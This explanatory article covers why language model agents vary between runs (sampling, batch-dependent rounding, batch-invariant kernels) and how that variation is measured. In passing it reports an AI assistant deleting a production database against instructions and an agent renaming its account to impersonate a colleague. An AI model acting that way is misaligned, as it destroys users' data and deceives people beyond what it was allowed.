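# Sampling Randomness and Behavioral Unpredictability in Language Model Agents

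## What is the difference between a random agent and an unpredictable one?

A language model agent is a language model run in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as a command line, a web browser or a company's customer database. A program around the model carries out the request, the model reads the result, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a final message. Two runs of the same agent on the same task often differ, usually by design, because most agents use a random number generator to help pick every word. People also call an agent unpredictable when it does something nobody expected. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which the AI assistant of the software company Replit deleted a production database against instructions. Chance may or may not have contributed to that deletion, and people could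 call the agent unpredictable either way.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that an average success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails on particular tasks from one that fails at random equally often. Suppose two agents both average 80 percent on the same hundred tasks. The first fails the same twenty tasks every time, so its operator can learn which they are and stop assigning them to it. The second has a one-in-five chance of failing on any task, so its operator cannot know which tasks to avoid, but a second attempt will usually work.

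### How a model picks its next token

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It computes these scores through a long chain of arithmetic on fixed numbers, called weights, normally without any random draws. Training does use deliberate randomness, for instance by zeroing some of the network's internal values at random, but developers normally switch this off once the model is in use, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*.

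Scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them sum to one. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores before the exponential, and a temperature of 2 halves them:

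| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

(Rounding makes two of the rows add up to 101.) Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, only how much more likely a higher-scoring token is to be chosen. A token that scores one point more than another is 7.4 times as likely to be chosen at temperature 0.5, 2.7 times as likely at temperature 1 and 1.6 times as likely at temperature 2.

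Decoding turns these probabilities into a token. A sampling decoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths equal the tokens' probabilities, generates a random number in that interval, and picks the token whose segment contains the number. Top-p sampling first keeps only the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities total at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. In the example at temperature 1, a p of 0.9 removes the third token and leaves the others at 73 and 27 percent. Greedy decoding uses no random number and always picks the most probable token. In practice, programs treat "temperature zero" as a special case and use greedy decoding, because the temperature formula would require dividing by zero.

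The random numbers come from a pseudorandom generator, an ordinary algorithm that expands a starting value, the seed, into a long sequence that passes for random. Reusing the seed reproduces the sequence. Hydari and Iqbal show by induction why this can make sampled text repeatable. If two copies of a model start with the same text and seed, they compute the same probabilities, use the same random number, and append the same token, so their texts still match at the next step. The argument requires the probabilities to match at every step, and they may not on a provider's shared servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that 1,000 responses to one prompt from OpenAI's 4o-mini, all with the same seed, branched into different texts. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model run on the researchers' own setup, produced far more consistent responses.

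### The agent loop

The decoder adds each token it picks to the text, and the model then scores the vocabulary again. An agent runs this loop inside a second one. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the second loop first-hand for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold, the program around the model, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the environment, such as the current folder, and the user's request. The model then generates text. If the text is a message to the user, the turn ends. If it is a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, the scaffold runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

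A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Earlier calls and results normally stay in the prompt, so whatever the decoder happened to pick early on becomes part of the input for every later step. A run, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a request, including every model output and tool result in order. The final message may be the least important part of a run, since, as Bolin notes, a coding agent's main output is often the code it has written or edited on the user's machine.

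### Four cases

"Random" describes how a process arrives at its outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* gives the example of a coin that shows heads by chance if someone tossed it, but not if someone set it down heads up. The coin looks the same either way. Similarly, you can't tell from a single output whether a token was drawn at random, because a sampler can return the same token that greedy decoding would. At temperature 1, the sampler in the example above does so two times out of three.

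"Unpredictable" describes how an outcome stands to somebody who is trying to forecast it. The two properties vary independently, which gives four combinations.

An ordinary die is random but predictable over many throws. Nobody can call the next throw, but 6,000 throws will produce about 1,000 sixes. Hydari and Iqbal use a toy support agent whose next step is to look up the order with probability 64 percent, escalate the case with 20 percent, ask a question with 14 percent and deny the request with 1.9 percent. An operator who knows these figures cannot tell which customer will be refused, but can plan for about 19 refusals in every thousand requests or decide that this rate is too high.

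If a stranger loads a die and nobody has thrown it yet, each throw is still random, but the frequencies are unknown, so the die is both random and unpredictable. The same is true of an agent that samples its tokens on a kind of task nobody has given it before. Repeated runs would show how often it produces each behavior, at least on the tasks tested.

A pocket calculator is deterministic and predictable. An agent can come close to this if it decodes greedily on controlled hardware and repeats a recorded task it has already completed, using recorded tool results.

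People who talk about "turning off the randomness" tend to overlook the remaining combination, a process that is deterministic but unpredictable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mathematical example called the baker's transformation. It starts with a point in a square. Each step stretches the square to twice its width and half its height, cuts off the right half, and stacks it on top of the left half. If we record before each step whether the point is on the left or the right, then for almost every starting point the readings behave just like a series of fair coin tosses. Yet the procedure involves no chance, and the readings are the binary digits of the point's original horizontal position, in order. An observer who knows only the first ten digits can predict the first ten readings but must guess the eleventh.

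A greedily decoded model is unpredictable for a different reason. Even an owner who knows every relevant fact (the weights, the prompt, the code) has no general way to learn the output except to run the computation. The owner also can't run the model on every possible prompt in advance. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different texts of only twenty tokens, and an agent's prompt is far longer.

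Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, distinguishes two obstacles to prediction. A predictor may be unable to measure the state of a system finely enough, or may be unable to carry out the calculation. Letting the system compute its own future gets around these obstacles, but Eagle calls this "prediction by cheating", because a real prediction is a reasoned judgement about behavior one has not yet seen. Engineers accept this method as testing, and it works well for the exact situation tested. To say anything about the next prompt, the tester needs some reason to believe that the two situations are alike in the respects that matter, and determinism does not supply one.

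### Predictable to whom, and about what?

A process can be predictable to one person and unpredictable to another, because a forecast depends on what the forecaster knows. Eagle illustrates this with an example from the statistician Ronald Fisher, in which a woman claims that she can taste whether the milk went into the cup before the tea. The experimenters serve her eight cups in an order that must be random to her, but they must know the order themselves to interpret the result. Similarly, a seeded agent's choices look like coin tosses to the user, while an engineer with the seed and a full log may be able to replay them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server can look erratic to its users even without any random draw. It can respond identically whenever the full set of incoming requests is identical, but each user cannot see the other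 requests in the batch.

Predictability also depends on what one is predicting. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* considers a game against the chess champion Garry Kasparov. A weaker player can say with some confidence that Kasparov will win, but not which moves he will make. Similarly, the operator of a good coding agent is often fairly sure that the tests will eventually pass without knowing which commands the agent will run. Those commands could include a deletion the operator did not foresee, even if the tests pass as expected.

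Eagle would object to this distinction, because on Eagle's account randomness is maximal unpredictability. An event is random for a predictor when the present evidence does not change its probability. The objection has some force for language models, since a pseudorandom generator is deterministic and its output is random only to those who lack the seed. There is still a good practical reason to reserve the word "random" for the sampling process. Whether a decoder samples depends on its code and settings, not on who is observing it, and an engineer can remove the sampling step without learning anything about how the agent behaves.

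Other authors use these terms differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "chance" for the property of the process and "randomness" for disorder in a sequence of outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" for how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. In a perfect match, an agent succeeds on about 80 percent of the tasks on which it reports 80 percent confidence. Such a match would help an observer forecast failures, but an agent that cannot judge its own limits can still be easy to forecast for someone who has watched it long enough.

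### Where variation enters an agent

Sampling is only one reason why two runs can differ. Hydari and Iqbal sort the sources by the layer of the system at which they enter, and for most purposes five are enough:

| Source | What changes | Deliberate random draw? | What holds it fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The token the decoder takes | Yes | Greedy decoding, or a fixed seed if all else is equal |
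| Arithmetic | The scores, by tiny amounts | No | Identical hardware and software, and routines that always add in the same order |
| Tools and environment | What the agent reads back: live data, error messages, the time | Not usually | Recorded tool results, or a snapshot of the environment |
| Wording of the input | The text the model receives | No | A frozen prompt, including retrieved documents and the tool list |
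| Model version | The function that turns text into scores | No | A pinned version, where the provider offers one |

Temperature and numerical nondeterminism both alter token probabilities, but *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) distinguishes their effects. Temperature makes the distribution sharper or flatter. Numerical nondeterminism, the small run-to-run error in the arithmetic, adds noise that can change which of two tokens ranks higher. Greedy decoding removes random sampling but not this noise, so its output can still vary between runs. Tokens with middling probabilities are the most exposed to the noise, so a model whose probabilities are mostly close to 0 or 1 is less affected.

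Changes in wording can be obvious. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, one customer writes "cancel my subscription" and another writes "end my plan". Changes can also occur where users wouldn't look. Bolin mentions an early bug in Codex that listed some of the agent's tools in an inconsistent order. The team describes it as a performance problem because it prevented the reuse of cached computation, but it also meant that the model could receive different text even when the user typed the same thing.

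A new model version is the broadest change in the table, since it can shift the agent's behavior on every task at once. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) warns that providers may switch versions without notice and keep the same model name. An agent with greedy decoding and perfectly repeatable arithmetic can still be affected by this and by everything else in the last three rows.

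### What counts as the same result

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three things that people may want when they ask for a reproducible agent. Bitwise reproducibility means that the same input always gives the same output, bit for bit. Their definition rules out sampling, but a seeded sampler would also qualify if the seed counts as part of the input and the arithmetic doesn't vary between runs. Distributional reproducibility allows single outputs to differ but requires each kind of output to keep its frequency. If the toy support agent refuses 2 percent of requests today, it should refuse about 2 percent next week, with other seeds and on other machines. Semantic stability requires the meaning of an answer or the outcome of a task to stay the same over repeated queries and small changes to the input, even if the wording changes.

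Joshi and colleagues rank these from strictest to weakest, with bitwise reproducibility at the top. The ranking is slightly misleading, because a model can meet the strictest standard and still fail the weakest, stability of meaning. Bitwise reproducibility concerns repetitions of one exact input, whereas stability of meaning also covers inputs that differ a little. A greedy model could return bitwise identical output every time it receives the same phrasing of a refund request, yet approve the refund for one phrasing and refuse it for another, so the decision the customer cares about would still be unstable.

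Similar wording is also a poor guide to similar meaning in an agent's output. Hydari and Iqbal compare two database queries with nearly identical text. One selects records whose status is "active", and the other selects records whose status is "active" or "pending". If the next command deletes whatever the query returned, the pending records are deleted only in the run that used the second query.

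## Why do runs differ at temperature zero?

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so a model that receives the same prompt twice should write the same text both times. Hosted models often don't, and the reason was in dispute for some years. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that ChatGPT could return different programs for the same task at temperature zero. It listed several explanations proposed at the time: rounding errors, unreliable calculation on graphics chips (GPUs), and ChatGPT's supposed "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a few parts of the network.

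In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. On some tasks the best run scored 5 to 15 percentage points above the worst. When GPT-4o answered college mathematics questions after a few worked examples, it chose the same option in all ten runs on only half of the questions, and on no question did it write the same text every time. It answered 88 percent of the questions correctly in at least one run but only 44 percent correctly in all ten. Later papers often quote a gap of up to 70 percent from this study, which is the gap between the share of questions answered correctly at least once and the share answered correctly every time, not the gap between two runs.

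When Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs, without the techniques that commercial servers use to run faster, the output was the same every time. The model and the chip were therefore not enough to produce the variation. The team suspected that these techniques caused it but could not inspect the servers to check.

### Rounding makes the order of addition matter

Computers usually store fractions in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits however large or small the number is. Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the consequence with two sums that ought to be equal, where 1e20 means a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

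(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

The format in this example keeps about sixteen digits. The exact sum of 1e20 and 0.1 needs more than twenty, so the computer rounds it to 1e20 and the 0.1 is lost. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel before the computer adds 0.1, so the 0.1 is kept.

Less extreme cases are common. The lab took four numbers ranging from 1e-10 to 1, together with their negatives, and added up all eight in 10,000 random orders. The exact total is zero, but the computer produced 102 different totals, all of them tiny. A language model computes its scores through many layers of sums with thousands of terms, often in formats that keep far fewer than sixteen digits. Changing the order of those additions can change the last digits of the scores.

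### Parallel threads are mostly not to blame

According to the usual account, the order changes because a GPU works on many pieces of a sum at once and they finish in an unpredictable order. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), for example, attributes variation at temperature zero to hardware factors such as "GPU concurrency".

In an atomic add, many processor cores add their contributions to one shared total as each core finishes. The hardware ensures that every contribution is counted, but it doesn't fix the order in which they are added, so a program that uses atomic adds can give different results on identical input.

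However, Thinking Machines Lab points out that running a language model normally involves no atomic adds. There are usually enough sums to compute at once that each core can take a whole sum, so results don't need to be combined across cores. Where a program does split one sum among several cores, it can combine the parts in a fixed order with almost no loss of speed. Among common operations, the main one that still uses atomic adds occurs only in training. The lab also multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. The usual account is right that rounding is involved, but it gives the wrong reason for why the order of additions changes.

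### The batch changes the order

Servers process many users' requests together as a batch, because handling one request at a time would waste most of a GPU's capacity. Requests join and leave the batch between tokens, so its size can change many times while the model generates a single answer.

Batch size matters because a good GPU kernel, a small program that performs one operation such as a matrix multiplication, splits its work differently for small and large inputs. In *CORUN*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example with two cores and a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the row is alone in the batch, assigning it to one core would leave the other idle, so the kernel gives each core half of the row and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch holds four rows, there is enough work for both cores, so each takes whole rows and computes the sum as ((a + b) + c) + d.

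Suppose the computer adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, keeping three significant digits. In the small batch, it adds the numbers in two pairs. The first pair, 100 + 0.4, rounds to 100, the second pair is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. In the large batch, it adds each 0.4 to the total separately, and rounding removes it each time, so the result is 100. The exact sum is 101.2.

A batch of the same shape would give the same result, but the shape depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Their requests change how the server groups the additions, but their text does not normally enter the calculation. This also happens on other kinds of processor, as Thinking Machines Lab notes, so changing the hardware would not help.

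### When a rounding error becomes a different word

These differences are usually far too small to change which token the model writes. A shift of 0.003 doesn't matter if the top two tokens score 14.0 and 11.0, but if they score 14.031 and 14.029, it can reverse their order, and the model then writes a different token. When sampling with a fixed seed, the shift slightly moves the boundaries between the tokens' segments, which matters only if the random number falls very close to a boundary.

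In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how rare such flips are. They ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again on a busy server that batched them, and compared the first 512 tokens of each answer. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some pairs matched to the end. After the first difference, most pairs had almost no matching tokens at the same positions, because the model was now continuing a different text. An agent's text can include a command, so one flipped token can also change what the agent does.

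A longer output is more likely to contain a flip. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping, about 90 percent of 100-token answers would match a reference run, but only 37 percent of 1,000-token answers would. This rate is invented, and real flips cluster at near-ties between tokens. Atil and colleagues also found that longer answers tended to be less stable.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

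In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab tested the batch explanation. They gave Qwen3-235B, a large model with downloadable weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and let it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which end with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. Those eight answers account for at most eight of the 80 distinct texts, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72 versions later.

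The team then replaced the ordinary kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence for the suspected cause, because the team changed nothing else. The test used one prompt and one model, but the same mechanism would operate wherever a server batches requests and its kernels change the order of addition with batch size.

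### How batch-invariant kernels work

The only operations to consider are those that add up many numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, has three of them.

**Normalization** rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, using the average of their squares. With a large batch, each core can sum the squares for one token's list from start to finish. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so an ordinary kernel splits each list across cores, which changes the order of addition. A batch-invariant kernel can keep each list whole and leave those cores idle. The lost speed is tolerable because small batches finish quickly.

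Matrix multiplication is harder to make batch-invariant because GPUs have special circuits that multiply blocks of numbers at once. Ordinary software picks the block size to suit the batch and sometimes divides the long sums among several cores. Different block instructions may also add numbers in different orders. The batch-invariant version uses one block size and one instruction for every batch. Thinking Machines Lab reports that its kernel was about 20 percent slower than NVIDIA's standard library.

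Attention combines information from all the earlier tokens in a text, so its sums get longer as the model writes. The order of addition must not depend on how the server has divided the text. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and a server has already stored results for 80 tokens when 48 more arrive. Handling the stored and new tokens separately takes three blocks plus two, but handling all 128 together takes four, and the sums are computed in a different order. The lab solves this by putting the new tokens into the store before attention begins, so that the layout is always the same.

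Another problem arises while the model is writing, because each request then adds only one new token at a time and there may be too little work to fill the GPU. To create more parallel work, ordinary kernels divide the earlier tokens into equal shares, and the number of shares depends on the load. With four shares, for example, 1,000 earlier tokens are divided into groups of 250. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the share size at 256 tokens, so it always divides 1,000 tokens into three shares of 256 and one of 232, regardless of load.

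### What they cost

The lab measured the overall slowdown by generating 1,000 short answers with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU. The ordinary server took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42, about 60 percent longer than the ordinary server.

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, have since added batch-invariant modes. Estimates of the slowdown vary widely with the model and workload. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang produced 24 to 36 percent fewer tokens per second in its deterministic mode. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, one generation step for 32 requests on Qwen3-235B took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels and 88.4 milliseconds with batch-invariant ones.

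Reproducible output also slows requests from users who didn't ask for it. In one test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling eleven ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven required reproducible output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the total fell to 415.

Eliminating these differences can be worthwhile in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on text it has generated and the training program recomputes how probable each token was. If the generating and training programs round differently, the probabilities don't match. In one experiment at Thinking Machines Lab, this mismatch made the model's performance collapse partway through training. Training went smoothly once the two programs produced bit-for-bit identical probabilities, though a statistical correction also prevented the collapse.

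### Cheaper ways to get identical output

Two systems from 2026 are designed to reduce the slowdown. LLM-42, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, generates text with the ordinary fast kernels and checks it afterwards. The server holds back a group of new tokens, for instance 64, and runs them through the model again in a batch of fixed shape. This check is fast because the model can score existing tokens all at once. If they all match, the server sends them to the user. Otherwise, it replaces the first mismatched token with the checker's, discards everything after it and continues from there. It also replaces the stored intermediate results with the checker's versions, since rounding differences in them could change a later token.

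LLM-42 checks output only when a request requires it to be reproducible. In the test with eleven requests, it produced 911 tokens per second, close to the unchecked server's 931. When every request required checking, the server regenerated between 0 and 11 percent of its tokens, depending on the workload.

Zhao and colleagues got less favorable results when they compared LLM-42 with their own system. LLM-42 discarded 18 percent of its tokens on Qwen3-8B, 24 percent on Qwen3-32B and 45 percent on a mixture-of-experts model similar in size to Qwen3-32B. These figures overstate how many tokens flipped, because LLM-42 also discards the tokens that follow a flip in the same group. Zhao and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models do worse because a tiny change can send a token to a different part of the network, which then performs a different calculation. LLM-42 was also slower than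 batch-invariant kernels when 256 requests ran at once and all needed reproducible output.

Their own system, CORUN, keeps the ordinary kernels and makes every batch the same shape. It processes each prompt separately. During generation, it always processes a fixed number of slots, 256 in their tests, and fills the empty ones with dummy tokens. Most ordinary kernels treat every slot alike as long as the total doesn't change, so it doesn't matter which slot a request occupies. The step that took 88.4 milliseconds with batch-invariant kernels took 32.6 with CORUN. Across three large models and several workloads, CORUN produced 15 to 324 percent more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

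Padding is wasteful when there are few real requests. With a single request running, CORUN became slower than the batch-invariant mode once it used more than 64 slots. It therefore suits a large set of tests run overnight better than a chat service whose traffic rises and falls. Its guarantee also holds only while the hardware, software, number format and division of the model among GPUs stay fixed. The team tested it on 32 prompts per model, with only eight tokens per answer. Comparing so few tokens would miss most flips, but the test also required the probability of each chosen token to match exactly, which would expose rounding differences well before they changed a word.

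### Batch size is not the only thing that varies

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, looked for other sources of variation that batch-invariant modes might miss. A server may read a long prompt in one piece or in several chunks. It may process a passage as part of a prompt, all at once, or generate the same passage one token at a time. It may also reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same words. The team varied each of these in turn and counted how often the model's scores matched bit for bit. For Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, the results with one common attention kernel were as follows:

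| Serving mode | Different batches | Different chunks | Read or generated | Stored results reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

Both production modes still showed variation between batches. One reason is that some of Gemma's layers attend only to recent tokens. The attention kernel uses the length of the longest text in the batch to determine whether to mask older tokens, and divides up the work accordingly, so one user's long document can change the arithmetic for everyone else in the batch. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four production set-ups the team tried passed every test. The table overstates how often a user would notice a difference,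 since it counts any difference in the scores, and most are too small to change a token.

Vosti, the team's own serving program, chooses one kernel and one set of block sizes for each operation when it starts, and keeps them fixed while running. The team also provides a computer-checked proof that scheduling and storage cannot affect a request's scores, and a separate tool that checks the kernels. The proof relies on unverified parts, including the compiler and the GPU. In tests on seven models, all 5,488 comparisons matched.

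Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes. In simulated agent-like sessions with long histories and many turns, it finished 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast. It was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and the ordinary modes of both vLLM and SGLang. So far it runs on a single GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models. Some of those models limit how many tokens each expert may accept, so other users' tokens can affect a request's result, much as suggested in one of the 2023 explanations. Qin and colleagues also point out that their guarantee does not cover correctness, since a program that always returned zeros would also be deterministic.

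### What hosted services promise

All of these methods require control of the server. Customers of a hosted model can change only the settings that the provider offers, and providers promise little about reproducibility. A 2023 guide on OpenAI's developer site says the company will make a "best effort" to return the same result for the same seed and settings, but that "Determinism is not guaranteed". Each response includes a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the configuration of OpenAI's servers. If the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, the outputs will "mostly be identical". A matching fingerprint cannot rule out the batch effect, because batch size can change from one token to the next, while the configuration may change a few times a year.

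Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match. The documentation of LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, similarly describes the seed for Google's models as a best effort without a guarantee.

Even the seed isn't always available. In *Support for seed Parameter in the Responses API*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that the newer Responses API lacks the setting. In another thread, *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)*, someone advises people who need it to stay with the older Chat Completions API.

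Customers can't set many recent models to temperature zero either. This restriction is common among reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. When a developer tried to set a GPT-5 model's temperature to 0.1, the error message, posted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, said that the model supports only the default value of 1. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October, can reject requests that set the temperature or top-p. Anthropic's current reference for its beta interface lists neither temperature nor seed among the settings. Some older Claude models still accept a temperature, but the documentation for Anthropic's Ruby library says that even 0.0 will not make results fully deterministic.

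An agent built on one of these models will therefore usually vary for both reasons, and its operator can't switch off the sampling to see how much variation remains. The operator can still repeat the task and compare the results. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* did this with GPT-5, which wrote test cases for 43 software requirements in three separate runs. In each run, about 96 percent of the test cases were valid, but the number of valid test cases varied between runs for ten of the requirements.

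## How is variation across runs measured?

The most direct way to measure how much an agent varies is to run it several times on the same task under the same conditions and compare the runs. An agent that succeeds in eight of ten attempts at a task has a success rate of 0.80 on that task. Researchers average this rate over all the tasks in a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, and call the result pass@1, the estimated chance that a single attempt succeeds. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, note that most papers use only one run per task. Each task then scores either 0 or 1, which doesn't show how much the agent's results vary on that task.

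A benchmark average is also much steadier than the results that go into it, because good luck on one task offsets bad luck on another. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, gave eight agents three attempts at every task. An agent's overall score had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.6 to 3.9 points between rounds, while its result on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent, whose overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet on 16 of the 32 test cases, the agent passed the formal check in some runs and failed it in others.

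### At least one success, or no failures

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k comes from research on code generation. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k for work in which customers need the agent to succeed every time.

If we knew that an agent succeeds with probability p on every independent attempt, pass@k would be 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k would be p^k. In practice we have only n recorded runs, of which s succeeded. The usual estimates imagine choosing k of these runs at random:

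pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(s, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. For the agent with eight successes in ten runs, 56 of the 120 ways to choose three runs contain only successes, so pass^3 is 56/120, or 0.47. Only two runs failed, so every group of three includes a success and pass@3 is 1. Success still isn't certain, because an agent with a true success rate of 0.8 fails all three runs in about one of every 125 sets of three runs.

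A simpler method is to raise the observed success rate to the power k, which gives 0.8³ = 0.51 instead of 0.47. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a study with 20 runs on each of 507 business tasks, gives formulas for both methods. The simpler method overestimates pass^k on average. For example, if an agent solves a task half the time, the true pass^2 is 0.25. In two runs, the agent succeeds twice with probability ¼, once with probability ½ and never with probability ¼. Squaring the observed success rate gives 1, 0.25 and 0 in these cases, which average 0.375 when weighted by probability. The counting formula gives 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.25.

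Pass@k is useful when somebody can check several attempts and keep the best one, as with code that must pass a set of tests. It is a poor guide to irreversible actions, because a successful second attempt does not restore a database that the first deleted. Pass^k is closer to what an operator needs in those cases, but a formatting mistake lowers it as much as a deleted database does.

The gap between the two measures can also be misleading, because it is zero when an agent fails every run. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass@3 of 54 percent and a pass^3 of 31 percent on one group of 48 tasks. On another group of 18 tasks, the agent never succeeded, so both measures were zero.

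Both measures also assume that the runs are independent attempts at the same task, so testers have to reset everything the agent can change before each new run. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for information. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and never restored the account's name. Without a reset, a second run would have started with a false Alex Turner in the directory, so it would not have been the same task.

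### Outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure of repeatability that does not depend on how often the agent succeeds. If p is the success rate on one task, the variance of a single pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p). This is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

outcome consistency = 1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

A task that always succeeds or always fails gets the maximum score of 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. Eight successes in ten give (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and so do two successes in ten. The measure is only meaningful alongside a success rate, because it cannot distinguish a fairly good agent from a fairly bad one.

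The score also tends to be too high when there are few runs. Rabanser and colleagues used five runs per task. Five coin flips come out all heads or all tails one time in 16, which gives a perfect score of 1, and they can never score 0 because an odd number of flips can't split evenly. On average, a task whose outcome is a coin flip scores 0.2 after five runs. A standard correction multiplies the estimated variance by n/(n − 1), which lowers the score in the ten-run example from 0.36 to 0.29. Figures quoted from early versions of the study also need care because the team later corrected a mistake in how it had calculated this measure.

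### Did the runs take the same path?

Two runs can reach the same outcome by different routes, which matters if some routes are riskier than others. Rabanser and colleagues compare routes in two ways.

One compares how often each type of action occurs. If P and Q are the shares of each action in two runs, and M is the average of P and Q, their Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

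where the sums run over the types of action. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the runs have no actions in common. The other method compares the order of actions by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. In both cases, consistency is 1 minus the average over all pairs of runs.

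Suppose an agent has to clean up a folder, and we compare two later runs with run A:

| Run | Actions in order | Consistency of frequencies with A | Consistency of order with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | list files, back up, delete, report | – | – |
| B | list files, delete, back up, report | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C | list files, list files, delete, report | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Run B contains the same actions as run A, so their action frequencies match, but run B makes the backup after deleting the files. Edit distance detects this swap. However, run C, which never makes a backup, has a smaller edit distance from run A than run B does, because only one action differs. Both measures count every action equally, whether it lists files or deletes them.

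Neither method accounts for the target of each action, so deleting a temporary folder and deleting a customer's records count as the same action if they use the same tool. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) therefore adds a measure called argument consistency. For each step, it divides the number of settings that two calls share by the total number of distinct settings across both. If two delete commands both include subfolders but name different folders, they share one of three distinct settings and score 0.33. The method matches steps by position, so one extra step near the start of a run can lower the score for every step after it.

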